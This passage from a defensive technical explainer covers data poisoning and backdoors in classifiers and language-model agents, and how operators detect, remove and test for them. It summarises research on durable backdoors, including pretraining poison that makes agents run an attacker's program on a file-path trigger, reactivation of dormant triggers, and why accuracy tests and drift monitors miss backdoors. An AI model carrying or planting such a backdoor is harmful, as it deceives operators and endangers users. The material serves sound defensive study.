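Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor less persistent. Li and colleagues found that persistence first rose with the poisoned share and then fell, eventually to zero. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) likewise reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed three common backdoors when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned but generally failed at 5% or less. This is a problem for operators because an attacker who wants to avoid notice will plant few examples.

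The 2023 result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Truong and colleagues, who poisoned only about 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 2% of the flower images and still saw large drops. The amount of clean data and the size of the adjustments may explain the difference. An operator therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning recipe that removed one backdoor will remove another.

### Mixing in clean data or training on it afterwards

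Souly and colleagues found that the effect of clean data on a poisoning attack depended on the order of the training examples. Adding clean data barely weakened the attack when they mixed the poisoned examples in with the clean ones, in datasets of up to 100,000 examples. But the attack success rate fell almost to zero when they put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with 100,000 clean ones.

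A neural network tends to forget what it learned from examples it is no longer trained on. If a company retrains from scratch on its whole archive, each new model learns the poisoned examples again. Fine-tuning the old model only on new, clean data may make it forget them. Training from scratch is therefore safer only if the operator has removed the poison from the data. Fine-tuning on the archive starts with a poisoned model and trains it on the poisoned examples again. When Goel and colleagues tried this on a dataset with undiscovered poisoned images, the backdoor remained.

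A model can forget a backdoor slowly and incompletely. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All the backdoors started with a success rate of almost 100%. The rate fell only gradually, and how fast it fell depended on how they had originally mixed the poisoned and clean data.

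Attackers can also design a backdoor to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) shows that three common backdoors disappeared as an image classifier learned a series of new tasks. It also proposes an attack that stores the backdoor in parts of the network that are important for classification and change little during later training. Further training is therefore a weaker defense against attackers who have planned for it.

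A low attack success rate may also overstate how well a repair worked. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that backdoors often remained inactive in models after standard repairs, and that small changes to the original trigger made them work again. An operator who tests only the original trigger would miss the remaining backdoor.

Recent results on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or using other software, are less encouraging than the older ones on images. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on up to about 5,000 clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on a customer-service test and 100% of the time on a web-browsing test. These agents are much larger and more complex than most classifiers, but some classifiers, including the guardrails described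 earlier, are also language models.

### Labels from the old model

Self-labelling can restore a backdoor after the operator has discarded the old weights and the original poisoned data. Suppose the company with the six-month window has its old spam filter label each month's mail, and a spammer sends 50 messages a month with the trigger. The filter labels them all as good. After six months, the window contains 300 poisoned examples, more than the original 200. A new filter trained from scratch on that window would probably learn the backdoor and pass it on the same way.

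If nobody sends messages with the trigger, the backdoor may disappear. In knowledge distillation, a close relative of self-labelling, a new model (the student) learns to match the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested teachers with conventional backdoors, whose triggers are artificial patterns. The attacks almost always succeeded on the teachers, but almost never on students that learned from the teachers' outputs for clean images. Those images didn't contain the trigger, so the students never learned the teachers' response to it.

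The same paper describes a backdoor that does pass to the student. The attacker changes only the labels, not the images, of examples that fit a rule based on natural features, such as unusually fine texture. Some ordinary images then activate the backdoor, and the student learns the teacher's wrong answers for them. The backdoor should cause some errors in normal use, so the operator has a chance of noticing it.

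A clean labelling model doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added a trigger to images and manipulated them so that a clean teacher model assigned them to the attacker's chosen class. The student model trained on those labels learned to connect the trigger with that class. Human labels would prevent this when the manipulation is too slight to change what a person sees in the image.

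An operator who suspects a backdoor should therefore stop using the old model's labels, including stored ones. The jailbreak detector described earlier relied on its own labels after the first month, so its operator would have to pay people to label several months of prompts.

### A pretrained base model

Developers often say they have retrained a classifier from scratch when they have returned to a pretrained base model and adapted it again. Sangfor, for example, starts each update of its guardrail from the same base. Returning to the base discards anything planted in the previous version's weights, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the base itself.

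Forgetting also doesn't build up across updates if each one starts from the same base model. Suppose each round of clean fine-tuning halves a backdoor's success rate. Fine-tuning the latest version each time would reduce the rate from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. Starting from the base each time would leave it at 50%, however many updates there were.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a backdoor in a base model survives later training. They trained language models from scratch on 100 billion word fragments, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into an agent through three further training stages that used only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name.

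The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of such requests. The two clean stages that followed barely reduced this rate, to 92.0% and then 91.3%. Smaller models produced the command less often, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path, even the largest model produced the command for only 10.5% of requests.

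These percentages are higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them included the command. If every attempt had the same chance, about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. A rate that low is still dangerous for an agent that handles many requests, because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

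The attack worked best when the poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact, such as in a note about a routine software fix. When the documents showed sample conversations in which an agent ran the command, the attack's success rate after clean training was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a learned style of response more easily than a learned fact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it survives.

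Souly and colleagues got a more hopeful result with their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But these examples directly opposed the behaviour the backdoor caused, and an operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose such examples.

Switching to another base model removes the backdoor only if the new one doesn't contain it. Two base models trained on the same public web pages could both have learned from the same poisoned documents. Training a classifier from random weights avoids inheriting a backdoor but is often impractical, because an operator with a few thousand labelled examples relies on the base model for most of what the classifier can do.

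### Why accuracy tests and drift alarms miss a backdoor

A backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy. In the flower experiments of Truong and colleagues, ResNet50 classified 88% of clean images correctly while the black-square attack succeeded 75% of the time. After clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success to 8%, accuracy on clean images was 89%. Souly and colleagues compared a language model with and without a backdoor on eight standard tests, and the scores never differed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues found average scores of 58.5% for their largest poisoned models and 58.3% for a clean one.

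A model with the backdoor can even score higher than a repaired one if the operator tests them on part of a poisoned archive. Some of the test examples contain the trigger and the attacker's label, and the repaired model is marked wrong when it doesn't predict that label. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned NasNet on clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 93%. On test images from the poisoned dataset, it fell from between 92% and 93% to 91%, at least partly because the backdoor had weakened. An operator who releases a new model only if it matches the old one on such a test could reject the repaired model.

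Drift alarms are no better at detecting a backdoor that an attacker uses rarely. Suppose a classifier makes 100,000 predictions a day with an error rate of 3.00%, and an attacker sends 20 inputs containing the trigger. If the classifier misclassifies all 20, the error rate rises to 3.02%, which is far too small a change to set off any of the error monitors described earlier.

The same 20 inputs can shift the distribution of any one feature by at most 0.02 percentage points. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reaches p < 0.001 only when the gap is at least about 0.9 points. A detector that examines inputs one at a time is more likely to detect an unusual trigger. But the trigger may not look unusual if the poisoned examples are still in the training data the detector uses for comparison.

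To measure a surviving backdoor, an operator has to test the model on inputs with the trigger. If the operator has found some poisoned examples and can identify the trigger, they may only need to add it to clean test inputs and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. Without knowing the trigger, the operator can't measure the attack success rate this way, even with a very large test set.

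## Removing the poison and retraining safely

An operator who discovers that someone has poisoned a classifier's training data must first find the planted examples. The operator can then choose a clean dataset and model to start from, repair or retrain the classifier, and test the result before releasing it.

### Finding the planted examples

Filters search the training data for examples that produce unusual responses in the model. Activation clustering, for instance, records the last hidden layer's outputs for every training example. It splits each class into two groups by those outputs and, if the groups are clearly separate, treats the smaller one as poisoned. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs after adding a small patch to 500 of them and changing their labels. The filter caught 95% of the poisoned images, but only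 2.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. It therefore flagged about 21,000 clean images, more than 40% of the dataset.

An operator who has seen the attack work can search for the poison more precisely by tracing a wrong prediction back to the training examples that caused it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) group training examples by their effect on the model's weights and use a quick, approximate method to remove one group's influence. If the model still makes the same wrong prediction, that group probably didn't cause it, so they set the group aside. They then regroup the remaining examples and repeat until only the ones responsible are left.

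Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, this method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At those minimum rates, it would find 484 of 500 poisoned examples, miss 16 and wrongly flag about 8 clean ones. By comparison, a backdoor survived in experiments by Goel and colleagues when 100 poisoned images were left. False positives matter because the operator may accuse a data supplier based on the results.

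Tracing starts from a wrong prediction and finds only the attack that caused it. If an attacker has planted two separate backdoors and used only one, the other stays in the data. Evasion or an ordinary classifier mistake can also produce the same error without any poisoning.

An older way to trace a prediction uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to it. The influence of a training example z on the prediction for an input x is:

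influence = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(x) and g(z) show how the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would change on x and on z if each weight changed slightly. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, adjusts for how the weights interact. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a backdoor on CIFAR-10, both precision and the share of poison found were below 69%. Accuracy was poor partly because poisoned examples work as a group, so each one's contribution is small and hard to measure. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

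Δ-Influence gets better results by measuring how each training example's influence changes when the operator alters the input. The operator takes one input that the attack caused the model to misclassify, alters it by blurring it, rotating it or shifting its colours, and pairs it with a random label. The influence of poisoned examples falls consistently, while that of clean examples shows no clear pattern. After many alterations, the method flags the training examples whose influence fell sharply after nearly every one.

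Li and colleagues tried three attacks on each of two image datasets. They counted a repair as successful if retraining without the flagged images cut the attack success rate below 5%. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases, and the next best methods succeeded in three. It still flagged many clean images. When the trigger was an invisible pattern spread over the whole image, it found all 125 poisoned images in one dataset but flagged about 4,200 clean ones, or 8% of the data.

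Some poisoned examples contribute much more to an attack than others. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack without a trigger, designed to make the model misclassify one particular image. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only about 97 of the attack's 500 poisoned images. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely, while removing only the other 403 left it fully effective. Stopping the invisible-pattern attack, by contrast, required removing nearly all the poisoned images.

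Tracing needs at least one wrong prediction to start from, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has used. Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable, and the Witches' Brew attack still worked on CIFAR-10 afterward. Tracing works better from several wrong predictions than from one. In a test with a patch trigger on larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were actually poisoned rose from 49% with one wrong prediction to 67% with five.

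### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records show who supplied each example, when it arrived and any later changes to it. Suppose tracing flags 490 messages in a spam filter's archive, and the records show that 450 of them came from 30 accounts created in the same week. The operator can remove everything those accounts submitted, including planted messages that tracing missed. The operator can also estimate when the attack began from the date of the accounts' first submission.

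Similar tracing is possible in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that identifies the malicious participants after an attack.

Records are useful only if the attacker can't alter them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend a digitally signed database that adds each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. A digital signature is a code computed from the data with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone changes the data. The agencies advise operators to verify the database before every training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

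Signatures protect against an attacker who breaks into the server and alters the data after the filters have run, which Shan and colleagues describe as a way around filtering. They don't protect against poison that arrived through normal channels, such as a spammer's messages that were already in the archive when the operator signed it, because a signature only shows that nobody has changed the data since.

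### Going back to a clean version

The safest starting point is a signed copy of the pre-attack data and a model trained on that copy. The operator needs both because retraining on the current archive would bring the poison back.

Restoring an earlier version works only if the operator can date the start of the attack. Suppose a company saves its spam filter and a signed copy of its archive on the first of every month. On 20 June, it learns that messages with an odd phrase always get through, and it traces planted messages back to 12 April. The versions from 1 April are the newest that could be clean. But if the company missed an earlier batch from February, the April filter has the backdoor too. The first successful use of the phrase shows only that the attack had begun by then, because an attacker can wait months before using a backdoor.

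Rollback also brings back the errors that later retrainings had fixed. Suppose, as before, that each error costs $0.50 and the daily excess loss grows by $20 for every day of the model's age. Replacing an up-to-date filter on 20 June with the one from 1 April, which is 80 days old, adds 3,200 errors a day, at a cost of $1,600. If the attacker sends 20 messages with the trigger each day, rollback is cheaper than keeping the poisoned filter only if each of those messages does more than $80 of damage. Spammers' tactics from May and June would also work again, because the April filter wasn't trained on examples of them.

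If the company knows the trigger, it could instead block messages that contain it while preparing a replacement. This keeps the newer filter in service, but it fails if the attacker changes the trigger slightly and the altered version still activates the backdoor.

In either case, the company should retrain as soon as it has enough trustworthy data. It can start with the April archive and add later messages that pass closer checks, such as staff-labelled messages from long-standing correspondents. If the filter uses a pretrained base model, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises getting the developer's assurance that the model wasn't trained on any data known to be compromised. That assurance can't rule out poison the developer hasn't discovered.

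### Repairing a model when some poison is unknown

If the operator can't date the attack or find all the planted examples, there may be no clean version available. The alternative is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from an existing model. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to delete people's data without retraining from scratch. Full retraining gives the ideal result for privacy, but *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that it doesn't for poisoning, because undiscovered poison can remain in the data.

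Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the weights that matter unusually much to the known poisoned examples. For each weight i, let Pᵢ be its average importance for those examples and Aᵢ its average importance for the whole training set. Importance measures how strongly the model's performance on the examples responds to small changes in the weight. The rule is:

- If Pᵢ > α × Aᵢ, multiply the weight by λ × Aᵢ / Pᵢ, or by 1 if that is smaller.
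- Otherwise, leave the weight unchanged.

The setting α determines how unusual a weight must be before the method changes it, and λ determines how much the method weakens it.

Suppose a weight has an importance of 50 for poisoned examples and 0.5 for clean ones, and 1% of the data is poisoned. Its average importance across the whole dataset is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1. With α = 10 and λ = 1, the weight is over the threshold and the method multiplies it by 1/50. The result is the same whether the operator has found 10% or 90% of the poison, as long as the known examples are typical of the rest. The method also requires no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the undiscovered examples.

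The method depends on poison being rare. If a fifth of the data were poisoned, the same weight would have an average importance of 10.4. Its importance of 50 for poisoned examples would then fall below the threshold of 104, and the method would leave it unchanged.

Choosing α is difficult because the operator doesn't have a complete set of poisoned examples to test on. If α is too high, the backdoor survives, and if it is too low, the method damages weights that the classifier needs. *Potion*, the 2024 study by Schoepf and colleagues, measures importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to pick out the wrong weights. It then lowers α step by step until the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known poisoned examples falls below a fifth of its original level.

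Some of the attacker's labels are correct, so the goal of the search isn't zero agreement with them. If an attacker adds a trigger to random images from ten classes and labels them all as aeroplanes, about a tenth of them really are aeroplanes. A model that disagreed with every label would get those images wrong.

Schoepf and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which the operator knew between 10% and 100%. They measured how often each repaired model correctly classified images with the trigger, as a percentage of the result after retraining with all the poison removed:

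| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
| Full retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 |

Potion removed much more of the poison than full retraining did but, unlike retraining, it reduced accuracy somewhat. The original dampening method was less predictable and sometimes lowered accuracy by as much as 20 points. When the operator knew of only one poisoned image, Potion still removed 68% of the poison. Dampening had no effect in that case, and retraining removed only 19%, about the same as no repair. Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for full retraining.

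The advantage was smaller on some other attacks. The researchers fine-tuned a different kind of network on larger photographs and used faint waves across the whole image as the trigger. Potion healed 80.78% of the poison, dampening healed 28.75% even with Potion's method of choosing α, and retraining healed 26.15%. The researchers suggest that a trigger blended into the image is harder to separate from the information the model needs. With a patch trigger on ImageNet, Potion healed 70.83%, compared with 68.13% for dampening and 39.80% for retraining.

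Potion isn't suited to wrong labels on unaltered images, and its developers didn't test it on them. If an attacker swaps the labels of some cats and dogs, the mislabeled examples have no common trigger. Removing what the model learned from the known mislabeled examples therefore does little to undo the effect of the rest.

Other unlearning methods have similar gaps, even when the operator knows every poisoned example. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under this condition. None worked against all the attacks, which included backdoors, errors on chosen inputs and damage to overall accuracy. In a further, harmless attack used only to detect leftover influence, the researchers added random noise to some training examples and later checked whether the model's responses still correlated with it. They concluded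 that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining. That comparison applies when the operator can remove all the poison before retraining, so it doesn't contradict the Potion results.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) also assumed that all the poison was known. In its test with a patch trigger on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, most methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high, but five failed. Two of those five were among the best at repairing a model with 2,500 flipped labels. Dampening removed the backdoor without harming accuracy, but lost accuracy when repairing the flipped labels. An operator who doesn't know what kind of attack occurred therefore can't rely on any one of these methods.

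The choice also depends on how many clean examples the operator has flagged by mistake. In the Δ-Influence experiments of Li and colleagues, when the list of suspects contained many clean images, dampening lowered accuracy substantially because it also weakened weights the model needed to classify those images. Retraining without the suspects lost little accuracy. Dampening is therefore more promising when the operator has a short, reliable list of poisoned examples, and retraining when the list is long and probably includes nearly all the poison.

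### Voting among models from different periods

An operator can also prepare for an attack by making sure that recent data alone can't decide a prediction. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a method called temporal aggregation. The operator trains a separate model on each period's data, for example each month's, and keeps the older models. The most recent models vote on every input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

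The method comes with a guarantee. If an attack began no more than τ periods ago, it can have affected only the last τ models. The attack can't have changed the result if, among the older models:

votes for the winning class ≥ votes for any other class + τ

If the rule for breaking ties favours the other class, the winner needs one more vote.

Suppose nine monthly models classify a message and the attack may have started up to three months ago. Six of the models are then certainly clean. If those six vote 5 to 1 that the message is spam, the other three can only narrow the vote to 5 to 4, so the message still counts as spam. If the six had voted 4 to 2 for spam, three poisoned models could have changed the result to 5 to 4 against spam.

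The guarantee holds no matter how many examples the attacker planted in those three months. The operator needs to know only the earliest date the attack could have begun. But the guarantee is only that the attack didn't change the answer, which is still wrong if the clean models are wrong.

A second guarantee covers attacks of limited length that may have happened at any time, and it depends on how many periods of data each model uses. A three-month attack affects at most three models if each uses one month of data, but it can affect five if each uses three months, because the poisoned months also enter the training data of later models. In a group of nine, the other four models couldn't then guarantee the result even if they all agreed.

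Both guarantees require trustworthy dates on the training examples. An attacker who could backdate planted examples could poison the older models' training data as well. The voting models must also not share any other source of poison. Wang and Feizi built all their models on the same pretrained language model, so a backdoor in it could have affected every vote.

They tested the method on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between February 2012 and December 2017, into 41 categories, using the last 35 months for testing. They counted how many correct predictions met the conditions of the guarantee, without carrying out any attacks. With 24 models voting, each trained on one month, a sizeable share of predictions was safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy was only slightly below the 54.1% of a single model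 trained on the latest month. Eleven months is close to the limit for 24 models, since an attack that affects more than 12 of them can always control the majority.

This protection can reduce accuracy when data drifts. A model trained on a year of headlines would have classified 26% of world news correctly, compared with 59% for one trained on only the latest month. Accuracy on travel headlines would have risen from 52% to 62%, because those headlines changed less and the model benefited from more examples. Older voting models are also likely to be less accurate on fast-changing categories.

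The voting rule causes the delay after an abrupt change. Suppose a new law changes the correct label for a group of inputs, and nine monthly models vote. The older models keep giving the old label, so the vote stays wrong until five of the nine have learned the new one, which takes five months. The rule can't distinguish a real change from planted data when both appear only in recent months, so more protection against planted data means slower adaptation to real changes.

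The extra training compute is small, because the operator still trains only one new model per period. Running nine models on every input takes more compute, but the models can share most of their computation if they use the same base. If the operator later learns when an attack began, it can drop the affected models and keep using the votes of the others.

### Checks before a retrained model is released

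Quarantine means holding new data back from training for a fixed period. During the wait, recipients may report planted messages, and the operator may close suspicious accounts. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar delay for sites such as Wikipedia, which could freeze edits before publishing a snapshot so that reviewers have time to remove false text. Quarantine can miss a backdoor that nobody uses during the wait, clean-label poison that looks normal to reviewers, and a slow attack through accounts with a good record.

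Waiting also makes the training data older. If excess loss grows by $20 a day as the data ages, a 14-day quarantine costs $280 a day, or about $102,000 a year. If a successful poisoning attack costs $200,000 and the quarantine stops half of such attacks, the quarantine pays for itself only if the operator expects more than about one attack a year. Where correct labels take 90 days to arrive, the quarantine can run during that time and adds no delay.

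Quarantine does the most harm when opponents change tactics. In the earlier spam example, 80,000 messages with a new wording got past the filter in 16 days. Holding the examples of that wording for another 14 days would bring the total to 150,000. An operator can avoid much of this delay by quarantining user reports and automatically labelled data while letting staff approve urgent examples themselves. The staff then become the safeguard, and they may approve a planted example that looks like ordinary spam.

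The operator should also test each new model on trusted data, meaning examples from reliable sources, labelled by known people and stored separately from the training archive. This test can reveal poisoning that lowers general accuracy or swaps the labels of two classes, especially if the operator checks each class separately. It will usually miss a backdoor or an attack on one particular input. The operator has to update the test set as the data drift, or it could favour an outdated model.

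If tracing has revealed the trigger, the operator can test for the backdoor directly by adding the trigger to test inputs from classes other than the attacker's target and measuring the attack success rate. If the attack fails on all of 300 such inputs, the true rate is probably below 1%. The test should include altered versions of the trigger, because they can reactivate a dormant backdoor.

When the trigger is unknown, the operator can try to reconstruct it by searching for a small change that makes the model assign many different inputs to the same class. This search can find a patch in the corner of an image but can miss a trigger with no fixed shape. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) notes that reconstruction can't capture a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. The search also can't find attacks such as Witches' Brew, which don't use a trigger. The staged trials described earlier for ordinary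 faults don't solve this problem, because an attacker can wait until the trial is over.

The operator should repeat these backdoor tests after every update that makes the model forget deleted training data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes attacks in which a backdoor stays hidden at release and begins to work only after such an update.
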